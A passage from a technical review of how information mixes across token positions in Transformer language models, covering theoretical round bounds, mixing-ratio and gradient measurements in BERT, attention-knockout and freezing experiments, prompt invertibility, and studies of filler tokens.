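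Roughly speaking, each position in a Transformer corresponds to a machine and each layer to a round of messages. Sanford and colleagues prove that a Transformer with $R + 1$ layers can carry out any procedure that takes $R$ rounds, provided its vectors are wide enough. Conversely, a cluster can simulate a Transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the Transformer's number of layers. This takes about $N^2$ machines for $N$ tokens, because the proof assigns one to every pair of tokens.

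The main obstacle in the first proof is that attention averages messages, and several may arrive at one position in the same step. The sender therefore puts several copies of each message in different parts of the vector, so that the receiver can still decode the average. This requires wide vectors, with a width of up to about $s^4 \log N$ if each machine has room for $s$ words.

*Fast attention mechanisms* (2025), which extends the result to cheaper forms of attention, separates the cost of memory from the cost of messages. With a memory of $N^{\varepsilon}$ words and a communication capacity of $N^{\rho}$, its construction needs a width of about

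$$N^{\varepsilon + 4\rho} \log N$$

In this construction, doubling the memory therefore doubles the width, while doubling the communication capacity multiplies the width by 16. A more efficient construction may exist.

The theory of Sanford and colleagues is a mathematical version of the single-token processor. It allows any function for the computations at one position, including the queries, keys, values and feed-forward networks, so the only limits are the width of the vectors and the number of rounds of attention. If the vectors were as wide as the text is long, one round could gather the whole text at one position, and the network there could do the rest of the computation. (Researchers have recovered prompts from a single vector in trained models.) With narrower vectors, the information has to arrive over several rounds, however powerful the network at each position is.

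The problem of telling one ring of points from two separate rings of half the size shows why this matters. Every point has exactly two neighbours in both cases, so telling them apart requires combining information from distant points. A widely used conjecture says that the number of rounds this takes must grow with the logarithm of the number of points. If the conjecture is true, the number of layers in a Transformer with fairly narrow vectors must grow at the same rate, whatever its feed-forward networks do. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) still treats the conjecture as unproved. It explains that a proof would be hard because showing that even one efficiently solvable problem needs more than a fixed number of rounds would also settle a major open question about circuits.

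### How layers multiply what attention can reach

Sanford and colleagues also give an example of what positions can compute in parallel. The task is to find the previous occurrence of the current letter, move to the letter after it, and repeat $k$ times. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", and the "b" before that is followed by "c", so the answer is "b" for $k = 1$ and "c" for $k = 2$.

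A transformer can do the task with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers and does not need one layer per step. The early layers give every position a pointer to its next stop. In the following layer, each position reads the pointer stored at that stop, which takes it two steps ahead. Further layers extend this to four steps and then eight. Small trained models followed the same rule. Those with four layers learned the task up to $k = 4$, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16. Their attention patterns also resembled the construction in the proof. A diagram of the last position alone would leave out nearly all of the search, because most of it takes place at other positions.

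This doubling fails if earlier positions lack information they need. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) study an $L$-step task whose steps also depend on a question at the end of the text. The causal mask prevents earlier positions from reading the question, so they can't prepare the right pointers. Chen and colleagues prove, without relying on any conjecture, that a decoder with $L$ layers can do the task only if its size grows with a power of the text length. With one more layer, a small decoder is enough. An encoder, which has no causal mask, needs only about $\log L$ layers.

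The proof treats each layer as a round of messages between people who each hold one stretch of the text. It matters for very long texts rather than for models in use. With $H$ heads, $d$ numbers per head, $p$ bits per number and a text of $n$ tokens, it rules out decoders for which

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

For two layers and a million tokens, the right side is about 1.06, while the left side is 12,288 for a GPT-2 layer at 16 bits.

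## Measurements of mixing inside trained models

Researchers measure mixing by running a trained model on ordinary text, recording the vectors in every layer and estimating how much of each vector comes from other tokens. For BERT-base, a small encoder that Google released in 2018, the estimates range from 19 to 97 per cent. They differ because some are based on attention weights, some on the lengths of the vectors that attention adds, and others on how strongly each input token affects a later vector.

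### One attention step, split by source

The best evidence that tokens pass through a Transformer almost independently comes from *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021). They studied BERT and RoBERTa, a similar encoder from 2019. Both models learned to fill in masked words from the text on either side. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each and normalises after each attention step, as the 2017 Transformer did.

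Leaving out constant terms, the vector at position $i$ after attention is the sum of an own part $o_i$ and a context part $c_i$:

$$o_i = x_i + \sum_h a^h_{ii}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_i, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_h a^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$$

The own part consists of the position's old vector, which the skip connection carries forward, and whatever attention adds from that same position. The context part is everything attention adds from other positions.

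Normalisation seems to get in the way, because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole vector. But dividing a sum by a number gives the same result as dividing each part by it. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale also work on each part separately. The split therefore remains exact after normalisation. With $\tilde o_i$ and $\tilde c_i$ for the normalised parts, the context-mixing ratio compares their lengths:

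$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde c_i \rVert}{\lVert \tilde c_i \rVert + \lVert \tilde o_i \rVert}$$

Kobayashi and colleagues calculated this ratio for the tokens in 992 Wikipedia passages, averaging 122 tokens each, and compared it with simpler measures. The table gives the average percentage contributed by other tokens.

| What the measure counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
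| Attention weights and value sizes | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, assuming that the skip connection supplies half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Attention weights, value sizes and the skip connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| All of these and normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

The first row is weaker evidence of mixing than it looks, because a head that gave equal attention to all 122 tokens would give 99.2 per cent of it to other positions. The third row uses an assumption from earlier work by Abnar and Zuidema. That assumption turned out to be far off, because the vector on the skip connection is much longer than the one that attention adds to it.

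A ratio of 18.8 per cent means the context part is about 23 per cent as long as the token's own part. If the two were at right angles, one attention step would turn the vector by about 13 degrees.

The ratio for a single token in one layer of BERT-base ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent and was generally higher in early layers than in late ones. In the middle and late layers, masked tokens took in more context (19 to 30 per cent) than tokens overall (15 to 20 per cent). The smallest version of BERT averaged 37 per cent and the largest 15 per cent. Frequent words took in more context than rare ones in BERT-base, but not in the smaller versions.

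These results come closest to supporting Lu and Guo's claim that tokens pass through the network "nearly independently". But they only cover encoders from 2018 and 2019, and the training task may partly explain them. Most words in BERT's input are visible and correct, so at those positions the model only has to reproduce the word already there. At every position, a decoder has to predict a word it can't see, which is more like BERT's task at a masked token.

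### Why large attention weights can move little

Besides the skip connection, two effects account for most of the drop from 97 to 22 per cent. First, the value and output matrices of the larger models tend to shorten vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate that, combined over all heads, these matrices multiply a vector's length by 0.88 on average in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. In the smallest version they lengthen it by a factor of 1.86, which fits that model's higher mixing ratio. Second, heads tend to give large weights to frequent tokens whose value vectors are short, so much of the attention weight adds little to the mixing.

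Averaging also shortens vectors. If a head gives equal weight to 100 value vectors of length 1 that point in unrelated directions, their average has length about 0.1.

Attention weights are also an unreliable guide because different weights can produce exactly the same output. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. A head outputs 2 whether it puts all its attention on the second token or splits it equally between the first and third. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that such alternatives exist whenever the number of tokens exceeds the number of entries in each value vector by more than one. With 64 entries, this means any text of 66 tokens or more.

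"On Identifiability in Transformers" proposes subtracting the part of the attention pattern that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, many heads appear to concentrate on the special token that separates two pieces of text, but this concentration disappeared after the subtraction.

In decoder language models, the first token plays a similar role. Many heads give it a large share of their attention, a pattern called an attention sink. A sink is useful because the softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1. A head with nothing to copy can't set them all to zero, but it can put the weight on a token that contributes little.

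For example, suppose a head at "fox" gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to "brown" (the numbers are invented). If the first token's vector has length 0.1 and the vector for "brown" has length 5, their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5. The first token gets 90 per cent of the attention but supplies only about 15 per cent of the summed lengths. If the head had given all its attention to "brown", it would have added a vector of length 5, so the sink in effect reduces the head's output by a factor of about ten.

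Many models also start every text with the same special marker. Under the causal mask, this marker can attend only to itself, so its value vectors are the same in every text. Copying them gives a later position no information about the words in between, except through the size of the attention weight.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue from theory and experiments that attention sinks help language models avoid over-mixing. Their argument connects with the theory of interacting particles, in which repeated averaging makes tokens increasingly alike. A head with a sink can leave most positions nearly unchanged and act only where it has something to copy. A measure based on attention weights would indicate heavy mixing at the positions where such a head changes the tokens least.

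### Small shares over many layers

A mixing ratio of 18.8 per cent describes one attention step, and BERT-base has 12. Suppose that each step keeps 81.2 per cent of what a position held before and that these shares simply multiply. After 12 layers, the share that has stayed at the position throughout is

$$0.812^{12} \approx 0.08$$

so about 8 per cent remains. With the lower mixing ratio of BERT-large, 15 per cent, but twice as many layers, only 2 per cent would remain.

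*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the same expression for an idealised decoder. If attention has weight $\alpha$ in each of $H$ layers and the skip connection has the rest, the direct path of the last token keeps $(1-\alpha)^H$. Influence that passes through exactly $r$ attention steps has a total weight of

$$\binom{H}{r}(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\alpha^r$$

With $\alpha = 0.188$ and $H = 12$, this gives 23 per cent for one attention step, 29 per cent for two and 40 per cent for three or more. Most of the influence would therefore take at least two steps, which the attention pattern of a single layer can't show.

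This calculation is only an illustration, because vector lengths don't simply multiply. Contributions can cancel or reinforce each other, and the feed-forward networks change them between attention steps. In an encoder, information about a token can also move to another position and later return.

Brunner and colleagues directly measured the combined effect of all the layers in BERT-base. They calculated how much the vector at each position would change in response to a very small change in each input token, then divided the effect of the position's own token by the total for all tokens. This calculation includes the feed-forward networks and any changes in the attention weights. They used 408 texts averaging 58 tokens.

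| After layer | Own share if 81.2 per cent multiplied | Median own share in Brunner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 30.6 |
| 6 | 29 | 14.4 |
| 12 | 8 | 10.7 |

The columns almost agree after the last layer, but the large gap after the first layer shows that they measure different things. The gradient method measures the effect of each of the other tokens separately and then adds up the effects. The context-mixing ratio first adds up their vectors, which partly cancel, and then takes the length of the sum.

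The same attention step can look like light or heavy mixing, depending on how the other tokens' contributions are added up. In an invented example, a token's own part has length 32.6, and 57 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The sum of those 57 vectors has length $\sqrt{57} \approx 7.5$, so by the context-mixing ratio the own part's share is $32.6 / (32.6 + 7.5)$, or 81 per cent. Adding up the 57 lengths separately gives $32.6 / (32.6 + 57)$, or 36 per cent. Kobayashi and colleagues also object that gradients measure how sensitive a vector is to an input but not how large that input is.

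A share of 10.7 per cent is still about six times what each token would have if all 58 contributed equally. In the first three layers, the token at a position always influenced that position's vector more than any other token did. In the last two, this was still true at 70 per cent of positions. Most of the remaining influence came from nearby words, although distant words had more influence in later layers than in earlier ones.

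### Combining the measurements of single layers

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) starts from the lengths of the contributions in each layer, as the context-mixing ratio does, then combines the layers by putting each layer's shares into a table and multiplying the tables. Suppose two tokens each keep 0.8 of their own vector and take 0.2 from the other in each layer. After two layers, each token's own share is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, where the second term is the part that went to the other position and came back.

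Modarressi and colleagues compared the results with gradients for BERT-base models fine-tuned on three classification tasks. When the task was judging whether a film review is positive, the two rankings of the input tokens had an average correlation of 0.77. The average correlation between the rankings from raw attention weights and from gradients was −0.11.

Applying the same method to Kobayashi and colleagues' full measure gave −0.21, but leaving out normalisation raised this to 0.73. Each BERT layer normalises once after attention and again after the feed-forward network. Modarressi and colleagues found that some of the largest learned scales in the two steps counteract each other, so counting only the first step distorts the result. The 22.3 per cent measured without normalisation may therefore describe BERT-base better than the 18.8 per cent measured with it. Leaving out normalisation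 affects the estimate of which tokens matter much more than it affects the average amount of mixing.

Gradients aren't a perfect standard either, so a high correlation shows only that two methods agree. GlobEnc also leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) compares the original token embedding in GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer decoder, with what the network has added to it. The embedding has a length of about 3.1. The added part has a length of 6.3 at layer 1, which is 67 per cent of the two lengths combined, and 9.7 at layer 23, which is 76 per cent.

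The two parts also point partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. If this value holds at layer 23, the added part has a component of about 3.4 units opposite to the embedding, enough to cancel the embedding's 3.1 units. The paper suggests that context overwrites the token's identity. However, the added part seems to include the output of the feed-forward networks, some of which comes from the token itself, so the 76 per cent figure probably overstates the share of other tokens. A network can also cancel an embedding in one direction and write the same information in another.

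### Counting the feed-forward step

The feed-forward network reads only one position at a time, but it can change how much each source token contributes to that position's vector. Suppose attention has added 5 from "quick" to one entry of the vector at "fox" and 2 from "brown" to another. If the network shrinks the first to 0.5 and doubles the second to 4, "brown" becomes the larger influence without any new information from other positions.

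Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured how feed-forward blocks change the mixing between tokens in several encoders and two small decoders, GPT-2 and OPT. They ranked how much tokens contributed to each other before and after a step, then subtracted the correlation between the two rankings from 1, so 0 means the order didn't change. The feed-forward networks averaged 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Normalisation changed the order more, with scores of 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2. The feed-forward networks often strengthened links between the pieces of a word or the words of a fixed expression, but the skip connection and normalisation around them partly cancelled these changes.

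*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses a simpler method, Value Zeroing, to include the feed-forward step. To measure how much position $i$ depends on position $j$ in one layer, the method sets the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and recalculates the whole layer, including the feed-forward network and both normalisation steps. The score is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs at $i$.

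The paper tests the method on sentences in which a known word determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", for example, the plural "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT chose the right word in 96 per cent of such sentences, so it must have used information from the deciding word. Value Zeroing gave that word more weight than the other measures did. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores, and Kobayashi and colleagues' full measure from 2021 made it look as if BERT hardly used the word.

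A second test used classifiers trained to read from the masked position, at each layer, whether the missing word should be singular or plural. They tended to succeed at the layers where Value Zeroing gave the deciding word a high score, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with only 0.12 for the 2021 measure. The paper also combined the scores across layers and compared them with the effect of blanking out each input word. Value Zeroing again did best, but its correlation was just 0.26, so even the best of these methods was a rough guide to which words affected BERT's answers.

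The same paper objects that the context-mixing ratio counts everything on the skip connection as the position's own information, even though after the first layer that vector already contains information from other tokens. For example, "fox" might receive information about "brown" in layer 2 and carry it unchanged to layer 12. The ratio would count this information as context in layer 2 and as part of "fox" in the ten layers after that. A low ratio therefore shows that each attention step changes the vector only a little, not that the vector contains little context.

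Value Zeroing scores rank the other tokens by how much each one affects a token's vector within a layer, but they don't give the share of that vector that came from context.

### What one vector still contains

Even a very short contribution can identify a token exactly, because its direction carries information too.

Brunner and colleagues tested whether the original token could be identified from its vector in later layers of BERT. They trained a linear map to recover the input vector from the later vector, then picked the closest match among the tokens of the same text. In the last layer, this identified 93 per cent of tokens correctly, although the original token's median influence was only 10.7 per cent by the gradient measure. The task is easier than picking a token from the whole vocabulary, because there were only about 58 candidates on average. The input vectors also include position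 information, which may have helped.

The token is harder to find without a trained map. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) examined a BERT model with extra training on film reviews. They compared the vector at the word "ashamed" with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. "Ashamed" was the closest match up to layer 9, the second closest at layer 10, and outside the top five at layer 11. The last layers may still store the word's identity in a form that a direct comparison can't detect. A classifier of this type also usually takes its answer from the first position, so the extra training probably does little to keep other words recognisable in the last layers.

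For a decoder, the more important question is what the last vector contains about earlier tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model starts from random weights and goes through ordinary training, two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same final vector at the last position.

The argument considers the squared distance $D(\theta)$ between the final vectors of two prompts, where $\theta$ is all the model's learned numbers. A Transformer's usual components are smooth enough that $D$ is either zero for every $\theta$ or zero only on an extremely thin set, like a curve on a sheet of paper. A single $\theta$ with $D > 0$ rules out the first case. To find one when the prompts differ only before the last token, one can choose weights that make a head at the last position attend almost entirely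 to the first position where the prompts differ. Random starting weights have zero probability of being in the thin set, and a finite number of training steps can't move them into it.

The theorem requires attention, but not much. If every attention head added a vector one millionth as long as it does now, the final vectors would be much closer together, but the theorem would still apply. It shows that information about the whole prompt reaches the last position, but not that the differences between the final vectors are large enough for the model to use.

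Nikolaou and colleagues checked for collisions in six language models, including members of the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families. They found none in billions of comparisons, and the smallest distances were far above the threshold they set for a collision, one millionth. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the distances grew with depth.

The theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. At 16 bits per number, GPT-2's final vector has 12,288 bits. Specifying any possible sequence of 1,000 tokens from its vocabulary takes about 15,600 bits, so some of these sequences must share a final vector. Most of them would be meaningless, and two ordinary texts might never share one.

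Nikolaou and colleagues also give a method for recovering the prompt, but it needs the vectors at every position in one layer. It tries each vocabulary entry as the first token until the calculated vector matches the recorded one, then does the same for the second token, and so on. Because only one token is unknown at each step, a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 takes at most about a million attempts, compared with $50{,}257^{20}$ possible prompts. Their theorem implies that the last vector alone determines the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

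### An estimate in bits

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many bits a single vector holds in Llama 3.2-1B, a small decoder with 2,048 numbers per vector. They trained a network to turn each vector into a string of zeros and ones and rebuild the vector from it. The training favoured strings with low entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify them. The estimates were accurate on artificial vectors with a known amount of information, up to 512 bits.

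Cho and colleagues then ran the language model on 262,144 texts and examined the vectors at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. In every layer, the estimate rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off. Deeper layers reached higher values and levelled off later. Because the first token has no context, the rise after position 1 is a rough measure of how much information attention has brought in.

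All the estimates were below 700 bits, about 2 per cent of the 32,768 bits that 2,048 numbers can hold at 16-bit precision. At 17 bits per token, 700 bits is enough to specify about 41 unrelated tokens, while the last vectors in the experiment had 1,023 tokens before them. Cho and colleagues conclude that each layer has a limited bandwidth, and that the model discards or distorts whatever exceeds it.

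This is consistent with the theorem that every prompt leaves a distinct trace, because two vectors can differ by an amount too small for the binary code to reproduce. The estimate covers only what the code captures, and the code loses some detail, so the true number of bits could be well above 700. In a separate compression test on the same model, the rebuilt vectors had cosines of only 0.68 to 0.86 with the originals.

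### Recoverable information and useful information

If a program can recover a token from a vector, the vector contains the information needed to identify that token, but the model's later layers may not use it. Conversely, a tiny part of the available information can decide the answer. In the sentence about Martha's pictures, the choice between "do" and "does" depends on a single bit, whether the subject is singular or plural.

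*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* reports a small test in which a gate used each token's vector to predict which tokens most needed the nonlinear part of a feed-forward network in GPT-2 Medium. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the gate scored 0.609 at layer 23 with the full vector, 0.605 with only the part that the model had added to the token embedding, and 0.567 with only the embedding. The added part was nearly as useful as the full vector, but all three were weak predictors.

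Cho and colleagues gave Llama 3.2-1B a sentence from a film review, preceded by up to eight solved examples, and asked whether the sentence was positive or negative. With more examples, the model answered more accurately, but the estimated entropy of the vectors at the last position fell. The vectors for different reviews became more alike, even though more text was available to attention. Their explanation is that the examples help the model remove details of the review that don't matter for the answer. A measure that equates mixing with the amount of information in a vector would miss this contribution.

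## Experiments that cut, corrupt or freeze attention

Researchers test whether a trained model uses the information in its vectors by changing what passes between positions and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the model relied on what they removed, or the change disrupted something else it needed. If the answer stays the same, the model already had the information or could get it another way.

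### Replacing the earlier tokens partway through

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested through how many layers the last position in a text keeps depending on the others. They used four decoder models with 6 or 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral, Yi, and Llemma, which has extra training in mathematics. Without retraining the models, they altered every position except the last from some layer $k$ onwards.

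In the mildest version, freezing, every layer above $k$ reads the earlier positions as they stood at layer $k$:

$$x_j^{(\ell)} = x_j^{(k)} \quad \text{for every earlier position } j \text{ and every layer } \ell > k$$

The current position still attends to the other tokens, but those tokens no longer change, as if every body but one were pinned in place. A harsher version replaces the earlier tokens' vectors at layer $k$ with random vectors of the same length, or shuffles their entries, and then runs the remaining layers as usual. A third version skips the attention step in all layers from $k$ on, leaving only the feed-forward networks.

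The main test had 194 questions of the form "What is the capital of Italy?" Other tests used sums of single-digit numbers and questions whose answers are passages from a given paragraph. The table gives the approximate layer, out of 32, after which each change stopped lowering accuracy.

| Task and model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, three models | 15 | 20 to 25 | 20 to 25 |
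| Sums, Llemma | 16 | 29 | never |
| Paragraph questions, Llama 2 | 18 to 20 | 25 to 27 | 27 |
| Paragraph questions, Yi | 25 | never | never |
| Paragraph questions, Mistral | 30 | never | never |

On the capitals task, the models could do without the second half of the processing at earlier positions. The last position could still read the frozen vectors, so mixing may have continued after that point. The noise result is stronger evidence. If the vector at "Italy" is random from layer 25 on and the model still answers "Rome", the last position must already have contained the information needed for the answer.

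Swapping vectors between prompts led to the same conclusion. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the vector at "Italy" with the vector at "France" from another question. This changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" when done in the first two thirds of the layers, but not in the last third. They suggest that a model first gathers information from other tokens and then processes it internally.

The sums don't fit this description well. Llemma tolerated noise only in the last tenth of its layers, and skipping attention lowered its accuracy to the level of guessing, whichever layer the skipping began at. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suspect that attention has to continue to the end because every token in a sum matters. The boundary between the two phases therefore depends on the task, and some tasks may not have one.

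Failures in these tests are harder to interpret than successes. A random vector is unlike anything the later layers received in training, so it may do more harm than just removing information. The noise and freezing tests also change all the earlier positions at once, so they can't show which of them the model needed.

### Copying a name from the prompt

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the two-phase picture. The study tested Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer decoder, on a very simple task in which a prompt mentions a name, for example by stating that Einstein is a friend of the speaker, and then asks for it. The tests used 100 names in five such prompts.

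One experiment cut the last position's attention to the name in eight consecutive layers at a time by setting the attention weight to zero after the softmax, which left the weights on all other tokens unchanged. Cuts in the first half of the network caused few or no errors, while cuts in the second half caused many, especially just after the midpoint and at the very end. Between those two places, around layer 24, a cut made little difference in most prompts.

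The reverse experiment let the name reach the last position only within a chosen window of layers, and took three runs:

1. The model processes the real prompt up to the start of the window, and the researchers save the vector at the name.
2. They insert this vector into a prompt that has a neutral word in place of the name, run the model to the end of the window, and save the vector at the last position.
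3. They insert that second vector into a fresh copy of the neutral prompt and let the model finish.

Windows in the first half never produced the name, but those in the second half did, and the best 12-layer windows succeeded nearly every time. He and colleagues left out cases in which the set-up itself led to a wrong name or a garbled answer, so the result covers only the more robust cases.

The late layers can therefore copy the name, but they need help from the rest of the prompt. He and colleagues next stopped all the words around the name from attending to it, while still letting the last position read it directly. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for Orwell or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for Tolkien. Two of the prompts also produced many outright errors. In one of them, the model had to pick the person's name from a list of an apple,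 a mouse, Nobel and a flute, and it answered "Mouse".

In those two prompts, the last position's attention to the name had fallen sharply in the late layers. When the researchers restored the old attention weights, nearly all the answers again referred to the right person, so the surrounding words had affected how much attention the name received. Those words mostly didn't hold the name themselves, since almost every answer was wrong when the last position could read them but not the name. A description after the name was a partial exception. "A physicist" after "Einstein" sometimes carried enough information to recover the name, but "a human" or a wrong profession hardly helped.

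The length of the arrow from "Nobel" in a diagram of the last position therefore depends on how the other words' positions used it in earlier layers, as in the invented three-token example.

The two studies are compatible because they remove different things. When the earlier tokens are frozen halfway up, the late layers can still read the name. The surrounding words also keep any information about the name that they received before that point, which can happen very early. When He and colleagues let these words attend to the name in layers 5 and 6 only, exact copying improved substantially in both difficult prompts. Restoring their attention in layers 12 and 13, or 19 and 20, also helped.

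Noise is different because it destroys the name. In the capitals task this does no harm after layer 25, presumably because the last position no longer needs information from "Italy". When the model has to copy a name, that name is still useful at the end of the network, so late noise should hurt. Neither study tested this directly, but the paragraph questions are similar because their answers are also copied text. On those questions, two of the three models never fully recovered from noise at any layer. The exact layers are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different models and He and colleagues tested only one.

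### When a subject's information reaches the last position

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to recall a fact that isn't in the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how the largest GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) do this. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

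Their method, attention knockout, works like an extra causal mask. It sets the score between two positions to minus infinity in every head of several neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J). Unlike the cuts by He and colleagues, this happens before the softmax, which redistributes the removed attention among the other tokens and so strengthens their influence.

Blocking the last position's attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the other words, "is owned by", in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. So the last position receives information about the relation first and about the subject later. The order was the same in prompts where the subject comes after the relation.

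The vector at the last word of the subject changes a great deal before the last position attends to it. Geva and colleagues used the model's unembedding matrix to convert this vector into a ranking of the vocabulary. In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 entries were words associated with the subject, such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" for "Iron Man". Cancelling the output of the feed-forward networks at that position in ten early layers reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling the attention output there reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

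Much of the processing happens in feed-forward networks, which fits the single-token view, but it happens at the subject's position, before attention carries information about the subject to the last position. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers an early version of the subject's vector, the answer appeared in those layers' output up to 50 per cent less often.

Attention helps produce the answer as well as deliver it. In 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the right answer was the top-ranked word in the output of at least one attention step at the last position. In these cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. The heads therefore picked out one of many associations, and their own matrices appear to contain some of the links between subjects and answers.

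In these experiments, the last position could still get information about the subject from another word that had received it in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues blocked attention in several layers at once to reduce this leakage, but couldn't rule it out. A drop in probability therefore shows that a route matters, but the information may still be useful even if the drop is small.

Later work supports the outline but not every detail. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockouts with prompts in English and other languages, and found that information about the subject and the relation reached the last position in layers 10 to 20 in both cases. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more to recall at the last word of the subject than the feed-forward networks did. The finding that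 feed-forward networks do most of the enrichment in GPT-2 and GPT-J may therefore not hold for decoders in general.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied a model that fills in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Its experiment restores the vectors at one position after a disturbance and checks whether the right answer returns. Across 194 prompts, restoring the subject worked best until about layer 24. Between layers 25 and 28, restoring the hidden position where the answer belongs began to work better. This test shows where information is, rather than where it moves as a knockout does, but both methods indicate that the subject's position matters mostly before this shift.

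### Deleting the small attention weights

The knockouts target particular words. In *Pay Attention to What You Need*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead removed the smallest attention weights. They set every weight below 0.02 to zero in LLaMA-3-8B, which eliminated about 25 per cent of the attention. The average score on four benchmarks of commonsense and science questions hardly changed.

Removing about 30 per cent left the models' output stable, but they lost some performance on complex tasks with long texts. Gao and colleagues estimate that a few tokens with large weights, mostly the first token and the nearest neighbours, often account for over 70 per cent of all attention. The great majority of tokens together account for at most 2 per cent.

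The size of an attention weight alone was still a poor guide to its importance. Among tokens with moderate weights, distant ones affected the results more than nearby ones, although the nearby ones received a larger share of attention. The model also answered normally when keywords were so far back that they received almost no direct attention. Gao and colleagues think other tokens pass the information along step by step.

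### Tokens that carry no information

Other experiments add tokens instead of removing attention. For example, a row of dots can follow every question, with the model required to answer immediately after it, without writing out any reasoning. The dots are the same each time, so anything in their vectors that differs from one question to the next must have arrived through attention.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with such filler tokens than without them. But in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt reports that filler such as "1 2 3" raised the accuracy of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on competition mathematics from 45 to 51 per cent.

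In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. One task was arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, and the other was multiplying two four-digit numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
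|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The effect varies with the model, the task and the filler, and the filler sometimes matters for trivial reasons. For example, lists of animals lowered the multiplication score of another model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 90.6 per cent to zero because it produced very long outputs instead of short answers.

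The best evidence that models use filler positions for useful computation comes from *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), which studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to 72 per cent on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31 to 61 per cent on small systems of equations. It helped when placed between the question and the answer, but not when placed before the question. This is expected if the model uses filler positions to process the question, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to later tokens.

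Attention weights in DeepSeek V3 suggested that filler tokens relay information from the question to the answer position. Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaked at 15.8 per cent, at layer 40. With filler, this fell to 3 or 4 per cent at the same layer, while the filler received 13 to 18 per cent. The filler positions attended to the question and to each other.

Brauer and colleagues also converted the vectors at the filler positions into rankings of the vocabulary. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had failed at addition rather than recall.

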